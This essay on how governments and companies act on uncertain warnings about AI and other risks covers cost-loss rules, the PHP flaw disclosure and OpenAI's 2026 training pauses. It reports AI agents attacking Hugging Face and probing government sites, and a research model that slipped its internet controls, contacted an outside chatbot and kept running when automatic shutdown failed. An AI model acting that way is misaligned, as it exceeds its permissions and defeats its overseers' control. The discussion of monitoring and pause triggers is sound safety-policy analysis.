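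Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that a launch was safe. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the dispute. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that each flight that survived some damage made damage seem more acceptable on the next one, and she rejects the idea that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Nurses who often see odd rankings from a hospital's AI model, with no harm to patients, could come to accept them in the same way.

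### Four reasons why warnings fail

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, nobody put the warning signs together. Jen Easterly, who led the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency from 2021 to 2025, recalls signs such as an FBI memo about suspicious students at flight schools in Arizona and intelligence that two known al-Qaeda members had entered the country (*Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, Oman Observer, 2026). Similarly, in July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence about the same attack.

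People in charge may also hear a warning and not believe it. Easterly mentions several analyses that predicted a tsunami large enough to overwhelm the Fukushima nuclear plant's defences, years before one did in 2011. In June, OpenAI's on-call team judged that an alert about a hacking evaluation was no reason to stop the evaluation. Two weeks later, the agents attacked Hugging Face.

Sometimes people accept that a danger may exist but cannot agree on what to do. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In 2024, one of its developers found the first signs of a flaw that attackers might be able to use to take over servers. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team developed several possible fixes, but each risked creating new weaknesses or breaking other software. The team made decisions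 by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. Nobody had yet found a practical way to exploit the flaw, which made delay easier. The Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure", and the team has started to change its rules so that a majority can decide.

Finally, the person who has to act may have too much to lose by acting. Evidence of bad mortgages accumulated for years before the 2008 financial crisis, but a bank that stopped lending would have immediately lost business to its rivals. Governments often respond to a failed warning by improving the flow of information, which helps mainly when nobody has connected the warning signs. Better information would have done little to stop a bank that already knew about the bad mortgages and was making money from them.

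### When it pays to act on an uncertain warning

Meteorologists have a simple rule for deciding when a forecast justifies action. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would avoid, and p the probability of the harm if nobody acts. Acting costs C every time, while doing nothing costs p × L on average. It therefore pays to act when

p > C / L

If acting costs 1 and avoids a loss of 50, it is worthwhile when the probability of the loss is above 2%. Most alarms about rare disasters are false. The one in the earlier example was right only 15% of the time, but that is still well above 2%. Responding to 100 such alarms would cost 100 and avoid 15 losses of 50 each, or 750 in total.

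People who agree on the probability of harm can still disagree about whether to act, because they face different losses. Suppose a faulty update would cost the invented city 50 but the developer only 5, in refunds and lost customers, and withdrawing the update costs 1. Withdrawal is worthwhile for the city if the chance of a fault is above 2%, and for the developer if it is above 20%. An alarm that is right 15% of the time would therefore justify a withdrawal for the city but not for the developer. A government can reduce this difference by making developers pay for more of the harm, or it can give the decision to somebody who considers all of the harm.

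### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each alarm separately, but people remember earlier ones. Suppose a sensitive alarm catches nine of the ten disasters that occur over 1,000 years and gives 50 false alarms, while a stricter alarm catches six and gives ten. With the same costs as before, if people always respond, the sensitive alarm saves 391 (9 × 50 − 59) and the stricter one saves 284 (6 × 50 − 16). But if people come to ignore the sensitive alarm more than 27% of the time and still always respond to the stricter one, the stricter alarm saves more.

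There is some evidence that false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of tornado warnings had been false. One remedy is to give the probability along with the warning. In an experiment by the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), people followed advice more often and made better decisions when weather forecasts included a probability.

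False alarms also take up the time of the few people who can check them. Between July and mid-October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. At most about one report in eight led to a published flaw, close to the 15% in the example. Each report might be worth checking on its own, but a small team can still receive more than it can handle.

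Irreversible steps also need more care than the rule suggests, because waiting may bring better information. Suppose an action costs 5, cannot be undone and would avoid a loss of 50. If the chance of harm is 15%, the rule favours acting, because doing nothing costs 7.5 on average. But suppose a test could show by tomorrow whether the danger is real, and that there is a 10% chance that a real danger would strike before then. Waiting for the test would then cost only about 1.4 on average:

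0.15 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50) ≈ 1.4

Acting at once would be better only if a real danger had more than a 63% chance of causing harm before the result arrived. The best response is often a reversible step, such as using the previous version of a model while engineers test the new one.

The rule also requires a probability, which may be unknown, but a range is enough if it lies entirely above or below the bar. If experts think an alarm has between a 5% and a 30% chance of being right, and the bar is 2%, they don't need to agree on a number. The decision is harder when the range includes the bar, as it did when the finance ministry had to decide whether to buy a backup system.

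### Deciding in advance

At Thiokol, managers set the standard of proof during an argument over a launch that NASA wanted. Agreeing on a trigger for action beforehand sets that standard before anyone knows whose project it will delay. In 2023 the UK government recommended that AI companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards for each one, and be prepared to pause if the safeguards were not in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards even during development once a model reaches the Critical level. However, a company can overrule its own trigger. Under the framework, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice.

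After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI adopted a rule that reverses the burden of proof the Thiokol engineers faced. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that alerts safety, security and research staff when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The cost rule supports this, since pausing one training run does little harm and is reversible.

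On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI found a gap in the controls on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, although a 30-minute rule was meant to ensure a much faster response.

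A drill could have exposed the broken shutdown before a model did. But in drills, people may practise for the wrong event. The army in Hawaii had three prepared levels of alert in 1941, and its commander chose the one for sabotage. A hospital that rehearses only a complete outage of its AI model would be unprepared for a model that keeps running and gives bad advice.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI responded to the September escape by halting training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It had already stopped some work after the Hugging Face attack in July. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

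*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also expected to have to pause again as AI developed. It decided not to continue training the model that had escaped, and planned a fresh run instead. During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

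The pause led to lasting changes. In October, OpenAI said it would no longer give frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

This is one of the best examples so far of an AI company acting on a near miss, since the escape caused no known damage. But OpenAI chose the conditions for resuming and judged for itself when it had met them. It also acted only after its agents had attacked another company two months earlier. A company that pauses alone may fall behind competitors, and joint action carries legal risks. TechSpot reports that calls for slower development from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Meanwhile,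 President Trump said the US would not be "putting on brakes".

### A weekly council with one person in charge

In the Oman Observer, Easterly proposes an AI risks council that would meet every week. Technical leaders from the main AI companies and senior US intelligence and security officials would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign models. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what to do now if it were true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, the gaps in knowledge, and steps to reduce the risk.

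The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who would be accountable for deciding what to do next. That official could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly bases the idea on the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a programme at her former agency in which competing companies shared information about threats. She thinks the collaborative lacked a regular schedule and clear consequences. She also thinks the council would not need a new agency or law.

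The proposal addresses scattered signs and unclear authority, two of the weaknesses in earlier warnings. The council would have held two of its weekly meetings between OpenAI's alert of 27 June and the attack on Hugging Face. But it could have discussed the alert only if OpenAI had reported it, and OpenAI's staff had dismissed the alert. Without a new law, the power to order tests would also depend on developers' cooperation, because the current US review is voluntary.

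Betts's objection applies too. Officials who imagine the worst plausible explanation every week would produce about 50 alarming assessments a year, and the person receiving them might soon stop reacting. It would help to record which warnings proved correct and to estimate the probability of each scenario. Giving one person responsibility makes delay harder to excuse, but a warning may go no further if that person doubts it. Lawfare raises the related question of whether the office Congress created to coordinate cyber policy is suited to AI risks that span many fields.

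A larger gap is that Easterly's list of members includes no hospitals, banks or power companies, although her earlier programme included infrastructure operators. The council would be well placed to notice a dangerous hacking ability, but not a shared dependency.

### Do governments need a crisis first?

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that foresight alone can produce lasting international rules. Their paper for the London think tank Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, points out that governments agreed on nuclear safety norms after the Chernobyl accident, and created the Financial Stability Board and stricter banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis. The 2017 WannaCry cyberattacks led countries to strengthen their national cyber authorities. Experts had understood many of these risks beforehand, but the researchers argue that in each case visible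 failure made it too damaging for opponents to keep blocking action.

On this view, the obstacle to AI rules is political. The US and China each want an advantage over the other, smaller countries fear losing access to the technology, and international bodies cannot enforce anything. More convincing warnings would not change those interests.

A good deal of historical evidence supports this argument, but choosing cases in which rules followed a crisis makes crises look more necessary and more useful than they may be. The Chatham House researchers include Covid-19 as a crisis that led to a disjointed response. Governments have also acted earlier. In 1987, before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole over Antarctica, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although the discovery of the hole was alarming in itself.

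The incidents of 2026 don't fit either view neatly. They led to inquiries, pauses and a voluntary accord, but no binding US law. Condon reports that in September, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers, even though there had been no disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. But it is much easier to agree to share information than to limit what companies may build, so the agreement is weak evidence that the deadlock has ended.

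Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing for a crisis rather than waiting for one. They expect a crisis to produce rules of some kind, and think those rules will be better if governments have already drafted agreements, set triggers and given their AI safety institutes emergency duties. Most of this preparation would also be useful for an early-warning system. Their argument is a weaker objection to a national body like Easterly's council, which needs no agreement between rival powers.

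### A warning that raised the danger

PHP's developers learned in October 2026 that a warning can help attackers as well as defenders. On 11 August, the security firm Calif had reported a practical way to exploit a flaw from 2024, and OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day. The PHP Foundation made the fix its top priority. The fix changed 390 files. The developers planned to give it privately to the companies that host the most websites before publishing it on 22 October.

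There were good reasons for secrecy. Suppose there are 10,000 vulnerable servers, and attackers who know little about the flaw would break into 1% of them in a week. A public warning and a fix would protect 80% of the servers, but attackers would now know where to look and break into 10% of the rest, taking over 200 servers instead of 100. If the large hosting companies installed the fix first, so that 95% of servers were protected when the warning came out, attackers would take over only 50. In this example, a public warning reduces the damage in the first week only if it leaves fewer than 10% of servers exposed. Secrecy is not safe for long either, because somebody else may find the flaw.

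The news leaked at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, and PHP brought the release forward to 14:00 the next day. For 23 hours, the public knew that a very serious flaw existed but had no official fix. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, describes how screenshots and rumours spread while a security company confirmed that the flaws were real. The rumours were right about how severe the flaws were, but much of the other detail was wrong. The most repeated advice applied to a different flaw, so website owners who followed it could have wrongly believed they were safe. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October.

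Attackers first tried to exploit the PHP flaws on 17 October, before the leak, and large-scale activity began soon after the fix came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Even so, the expected mass break-ins had not happened by 30 October, although many servers still lacked the fix. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the private distribution of the fix, but also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

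Before publicizing a warning about AI, a regulator therefore has to ask whether anyone could exploit the information. If the invented city's shared model has made errors by accident, the regulator can tell everybody at once to return to the previous version. If the model has a flaw that attackers could use, the regulator should first warn the developer and the services whose failure would do the most harm, and have correct instructions ready in case the news leaks.

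## Should governments rely on prediction, precaution or resilience?

People who agree that AI could do serious harm disagree about what governments should do while nobody can measure the danger. Supporters of prediction want governments to identify specific dangers early enough to stop them. Supporters of precaution would restrict AI until its developers can show that it is safe. Supporters of resilience want society to get better at coping with whatever happens. Resilience is the best default because it doesn't depend on a correct forecast. But it is not enough for irreparable harms, such as the release of an engineered pathogen, where the case for precaution is much stronger.

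### The case for anticipation

Some harms cannot be undone, so a government has to prevent them. A developer that publishes the files of a dangerous model can't recall them, and nobody can recall a virus that has reached ten countries. If a government waits for proof of such harms, it will act too late.

Predictions can also help people find evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, cite the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway on early research into global warming and the ozone layer. Scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and the predictions led people to look for it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts prediction and historical experience as evidence, alongside observed harm.

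The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that it run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

Anticipation matters most if there will be little time to react. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop that ends in vastly more capable models. If that is right, a government that acts only after the first serious harm may not get a second chance. But anticipation requires guessing correctly what to look for, and forecasters have no proven skill at estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe.

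### The case for precaution

The best-known version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration of 1992. Governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever creates the danger. Under these, an AI developer would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it, much as a drug company must for a new medicine.

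Nassim Taleb and colleagues argued in 2014 that this is the right rule for "ruin", meaning harm from which a whole system cannot recover. Suppose each new generation of AI models had a 0.1% chance of causing such a catastrophe. A government might accept that chance once, but over 200 generations the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

Benefits from the earlier generations could not make up for extinction, because nobody would be left to enjoy them. Taleb and colleagues would not apply the precautionary rule to ordinary harms, which societies can survive and learn from.

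Few official bodies go as far as the strong version. In their joint statement *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism, November 2026), the European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers accept that lower-risk uses can develop faster, but want stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for a discussion about whether the law should forbid the most dangerous capabilities. Yoshua Bengio has gone further, according to *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026), in an open letter asking workers at frontier AI companies to consider leaving.

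The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids every option, because restrictions create dangers too. If a regulator holds back a model that finds software flaws, hospitals stay exposed to the flaws it would have found. A government therefore needs some other basis for deciding which danger to be cautious about.

### The case for resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic argument for resilience in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He thought anticipation worked well against dangers that people understand and can predict. But a society that tries to prevent every unknown danger, he argued, will spend most of its money on harms that never happen and give up the trial and error through which it learns to be safer. It does better to keep general resources, such as money, knowledge and spare capacity, that it can use against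 any surprise.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute, they propose resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risk and warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI could make things much worse. In their 2026 essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they point to the history of computer security. When worms began to spread through the internet and cause billions of dollars in damage, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, built safer browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing fixes. Tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and defenders have come to rely on them.

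Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that restrictions on AI will not last. Governments can control nuclear weapons partly because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no similar physical bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading models within months. A policy that depends on keeping models scarce could fail if a single breakthrough made training much cheaper, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared.

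*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for how quickly control weakens. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. A rule for models above a fixed level of ability would eventually cover small firms and even individuals.

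Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages: somebody develops an AI capability, it becomes available, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most AI policy acts on the first two stages. "Adaptation" means reducing the damage at the other three while taking the available AI as given. If criminals use AI to write convincing fake emails to a weapons manufacturer's staff, the company can:

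- make staff contact details harder to find, so that the attack is harder to attempt (avoidance);
- train staff to recognise fake emails and limit who can open secret files (defence);
- keep some false documents on its servers, so that stolen information is less useful (remedy).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts resilience measures by what they do before, during and after a shock.

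| Function | AI-enabled cyberattack | AI-enabled biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | Stronger login checks, regular searches for weaknesses | Screening of DNA orders and of the customers who place them |
| Absorb | Isolating infected systems while backups run critical services | Early detection, contact tracing and quarantine |
| Recover | Rebuilding systems from offline backups | Stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and equipment |
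| Adapt | Incentives for better security, incident reporting | Stronger international biosecurity rules |

A 2026 guide for policymakers also starts from uncertainty. Three researchers wrote it with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The OECD article presenting the guide says governments cannot reliably predict the probability, timing or severity of many AI harms. The guide suggests that they reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread, and stay able to change course as they learn more. In the invented city, that would mean keeping manual fallbacks, staggering updates and avoiding a ten-year contract that ties the power company to one model.

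Resilience has weaknesses too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence that most of these measures work against AI risks. It also found that companies and governments underinvest in them because everyone shares the benefits. For example, the UK's AISI awarded up to £4 million in grants to protect societal systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience needs many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate, which the US government does badly. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is spreading through US critical infrastructure faster than people can protect against its risks.

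### The evidence dilemma

All three groups face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may lock in ineffective or harmful rules, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

Rules based on training computation show how early action can go wrong. They made sense when developers improved models mainly by training them with more computing power. Developers can now also improve results by giving a finished model more computing power while it works on an answer, which training thresholds don't measure.

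Waiting has drawbacks even if no disaster happens. The OECD article reports that the share of firms using AI in OECD countries rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. A hospital can follow a rule about fallbacks more easily before it has rebuilt its work around a model than afterwards. Waiting also may not give governments the missing evidence, because developers hold much of it.

### Can demands for evidence become a way to delay?

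In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, and said that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that year that governments should require a high standard of evidence for the risks before pursuing "highly committal" policies. The investor Martin Casado wanted regulators to establish AI's marginal risk first, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. This is reasonable, because if an attacker could find the same information with a search engine, restricting a chatbot makes it less useful and protects nobody.

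Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what they can measure, so they know more about test scores than about slow effects on society. There is also no evidence of a new kind of disaster until it happens.

Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to postpone regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a "demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". By Casper and colleagues' count, five of the 17 researchers in Bommasani's group had company ties that their article did not list. The article was later updated to note that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Such ties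 are a good reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

The two camps disagree less than their language suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, such as a ban, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include registration of advanced models, incident reporting, independent risk assessments and whistleblower protection. Bommasani and colleagues ask for strong evidence only for policies that commit a government heavily, and a register of models requires little commitment.

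Opponents of such rules say that the paperwork is a burden and that reporting leads to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that if lawmakers go further because of the reports, democracy is working as it should. The first answer is weaker because a promise that a company can drop is much less of a burden than a law.

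*Radical Optionality* takes a similar middle position. It advises governments to avoid overregulating now while building the expertise and legal powers to regulate well later. The proposal assumes a real possibility that AI will change society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did. It also depends on governments noticing in time that they need to act, which requires working indicators and triggers.

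In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. Howell argues that no risk assessment can prevent a harm that nobody can foresee, and prefers insurance and compensation after the event. That could work for a wrongly blocked payment, but not for a harm that kills the people who would be compensated or costs more than any insurer could pay.

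### Where the positions really differ

The cost rule for acting on an uncertain warning can be extended to locate the disagreement. Let L be the loss if a harm occurs and nobody responds, and p the chance that it occurs. Let s be the share of the loss that people could still avoid by responding after the first signs. A restriction costs R and removes a share e of the risk. If the cost of responding is small enough to ignore, restricting now is worthwhile when

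R < e × p × (1 − s) × L

Suppose the loss (L) is 1,000, its probability (p) is 2%, the restriction's cost (R) is 5, and the restriction would remove the whole risk. If people could avoid 90% of the loss by responding later, the restriction would save only 2 on average, less than its cost. If they could avoid only 10%, it would save 18 and be well worth its cost. But if in this second case the restriction removed only a fifth of the risk, because similar models were soon available elsewhere, it would save 3.6, again less than its cost.

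Supporters of precaution think s is close to zero for the worst harms, because they are irreversible or leave no lead time. Kapoor and Narayanan mainly argue that restrictions remove little of the risk and have large drawbacks. RAND argues that the value of AI to a country depends on what remains after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, which is a reason to count the drawbacks of leaving AI unrestricted too.

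The calculation fails for human extinction because nobody agrees on a value for L, the size of the loss. If L is infinite, any chance of extinction above zero justifies any restriction that would lower that chance, whatever its downsides. The same reasoning would justify speeding up AI if AI had a tiny chance of preventing extinction from another cause. The case for precaution therefore needs a plausible account of how the catastrophe would happen, as well as a very large loss.

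### A fast cyberattack

An automated attack can do its damage within hours, but the ability to carry one out develops over months, and tests can detect that ability. If tests find it in a new model, restricting the model gives defenders some time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, and regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild measure that could help defenders if governments do it well.

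A short restriction on AI is useful only if people use the extra months to repair their systems. Large technology companies can do that, but many schools, hospitals and power grid operators lack the staff. Kapoor and Narayanan want these organizations to get AI-assisted security tests, and they want rewards for people who report flaws in the organizations' systems. A hospital with offline backups can also recover from an attack that no one predicted. Governments should therefore spend most of the money on resilience and use short restrictions to allow time to build it.

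Protecting one service at a time is not enough, because services depend on each other. A hospital with perfect backups, for example, still needs electricity. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work.

### A gradual loss of human skills

A loss of skill like the one among the Polish colonoscopy doctors leaves plenty of time to respond but has no obvious point at which to raise the alarm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it is hard to tell a temporary adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change, and that pressure to adopt AI leaves little opportunity to find out.

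Strict precaution is poorly suited to this kind of risk. If a hospital had to prove before using an AI tool that it would not weaken doctors' skills, the proof could take years, and patients would go without a tool that might find their cancers. The developer couldn't provide the proof either, because the effect depends on how each hospital trains its staff.

The hospital wants to protect its resilience, but that resilience is already disappearing. A general policy of coping with surprises would not reveal that staff have forgotten how to cope, so the hospital also needs a modest kind of anticipation. It could switch the software off for one shift in 20, record how well staff manage, and increase training if the results fall below a set level. Restoring the skill is fairly easy while the hospital still employs people who can teach it, and much harder after they retire.

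### An engineered pathogen

A policy of waiting and recovering is least suited to a pathogen that spreads between people. If infections double every three days, a two-week delay in responding means about 25 times as many cases (2^(14/3)). Vaccines and quarantine can limit the damage but can't reverse deaths. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in this field and that AI may increase that advantage.

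Some developers have already acted on this reasoning. In 2025, several released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker needs more than information. The attacker also has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and learn laboratory skills that are hard to put into words. Governments can act at those steps by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which also protects against attackers who don't use AI.

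This is a good argument, but it partly supports precaution in a different place. A company that refuses a suspicious DNA order restricts a customer before any harm has occurred. Since a mistake could kill a great many people, governments have reason to screen DNA orders, limit the most dangerous model capabilities for as long as that works, and pay for early detection and vaccines.

### The costs of watching

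Prediction and precaution both require somebody to watch what people do with AI. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning a serious attack. A monitor that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people. If the police investigated everyone flagged, they would investigate more than 1,000 innocent people for every attacker they found. People who know this may stop asking a chatbot about medicine, politics or their own state of mind.

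Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. A person who does not know that a monitor has flagged them cannot object.

Monitoring can also favour large companies. If compliance costs €2 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company that earns €100 million but 0.002% for one that earns €100 billion. Microsoft supports compulsory testing and wider identity checks on customers, and could afford both more easily than a start-up could. Thresholds that exempt small developers reduce this problem, but they also exempt small developers whose models are dangerous.

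Government powers may outlast the danger that justified them. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once limited exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteed access to private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later governments reversed most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But the surveillance powers that the FBI gained after a wave of dynamite attacks kept growing. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that with every powerful new technology, governments will permanently expand their control over what people may build and publish. If the law set an expiry date for these powers, legislators would at least have to justify each one again.

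Some monitoring doesn't need to identify anyone. A regulator can learn how many hospitals depend on one model without seeing patient records. Anthropic has built a tool, Clio, that uses AI to summarise and group conversations, so that analysts study patterns instead of reading individual chats. But Anthropic still holds the conversations, so users have to trust the company.

Statistics can protect people even when the question is embarrassing. Suppose a health ministry wants to know how many nurses can no longer sort patients without software. Each nurse tosses a coin in private. After heads, the nurse answers truthfully. After tails, the nurse tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A "yes" from any one nurse then proves nothing, but the ministry can still work out the total:

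true share = 2 × (share answering "yes") − 0.5

If 40% of 10,000 nurses say "yes", about 30% have lost the skill, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

Anonymous, aggregated data work well for tracking shared dependencies and fading skills, because the government needs only totals. They help least with the threat that most justifies surveillance, because they can't identify one person who is planning to release a pathogen. Governments can still limit the intrusion by monitoring steps that few people take, such as ordering synthetic DNA. Checking those orders with the manufacturers affects far fewer people than reading everyone's conversations with a chatbot.
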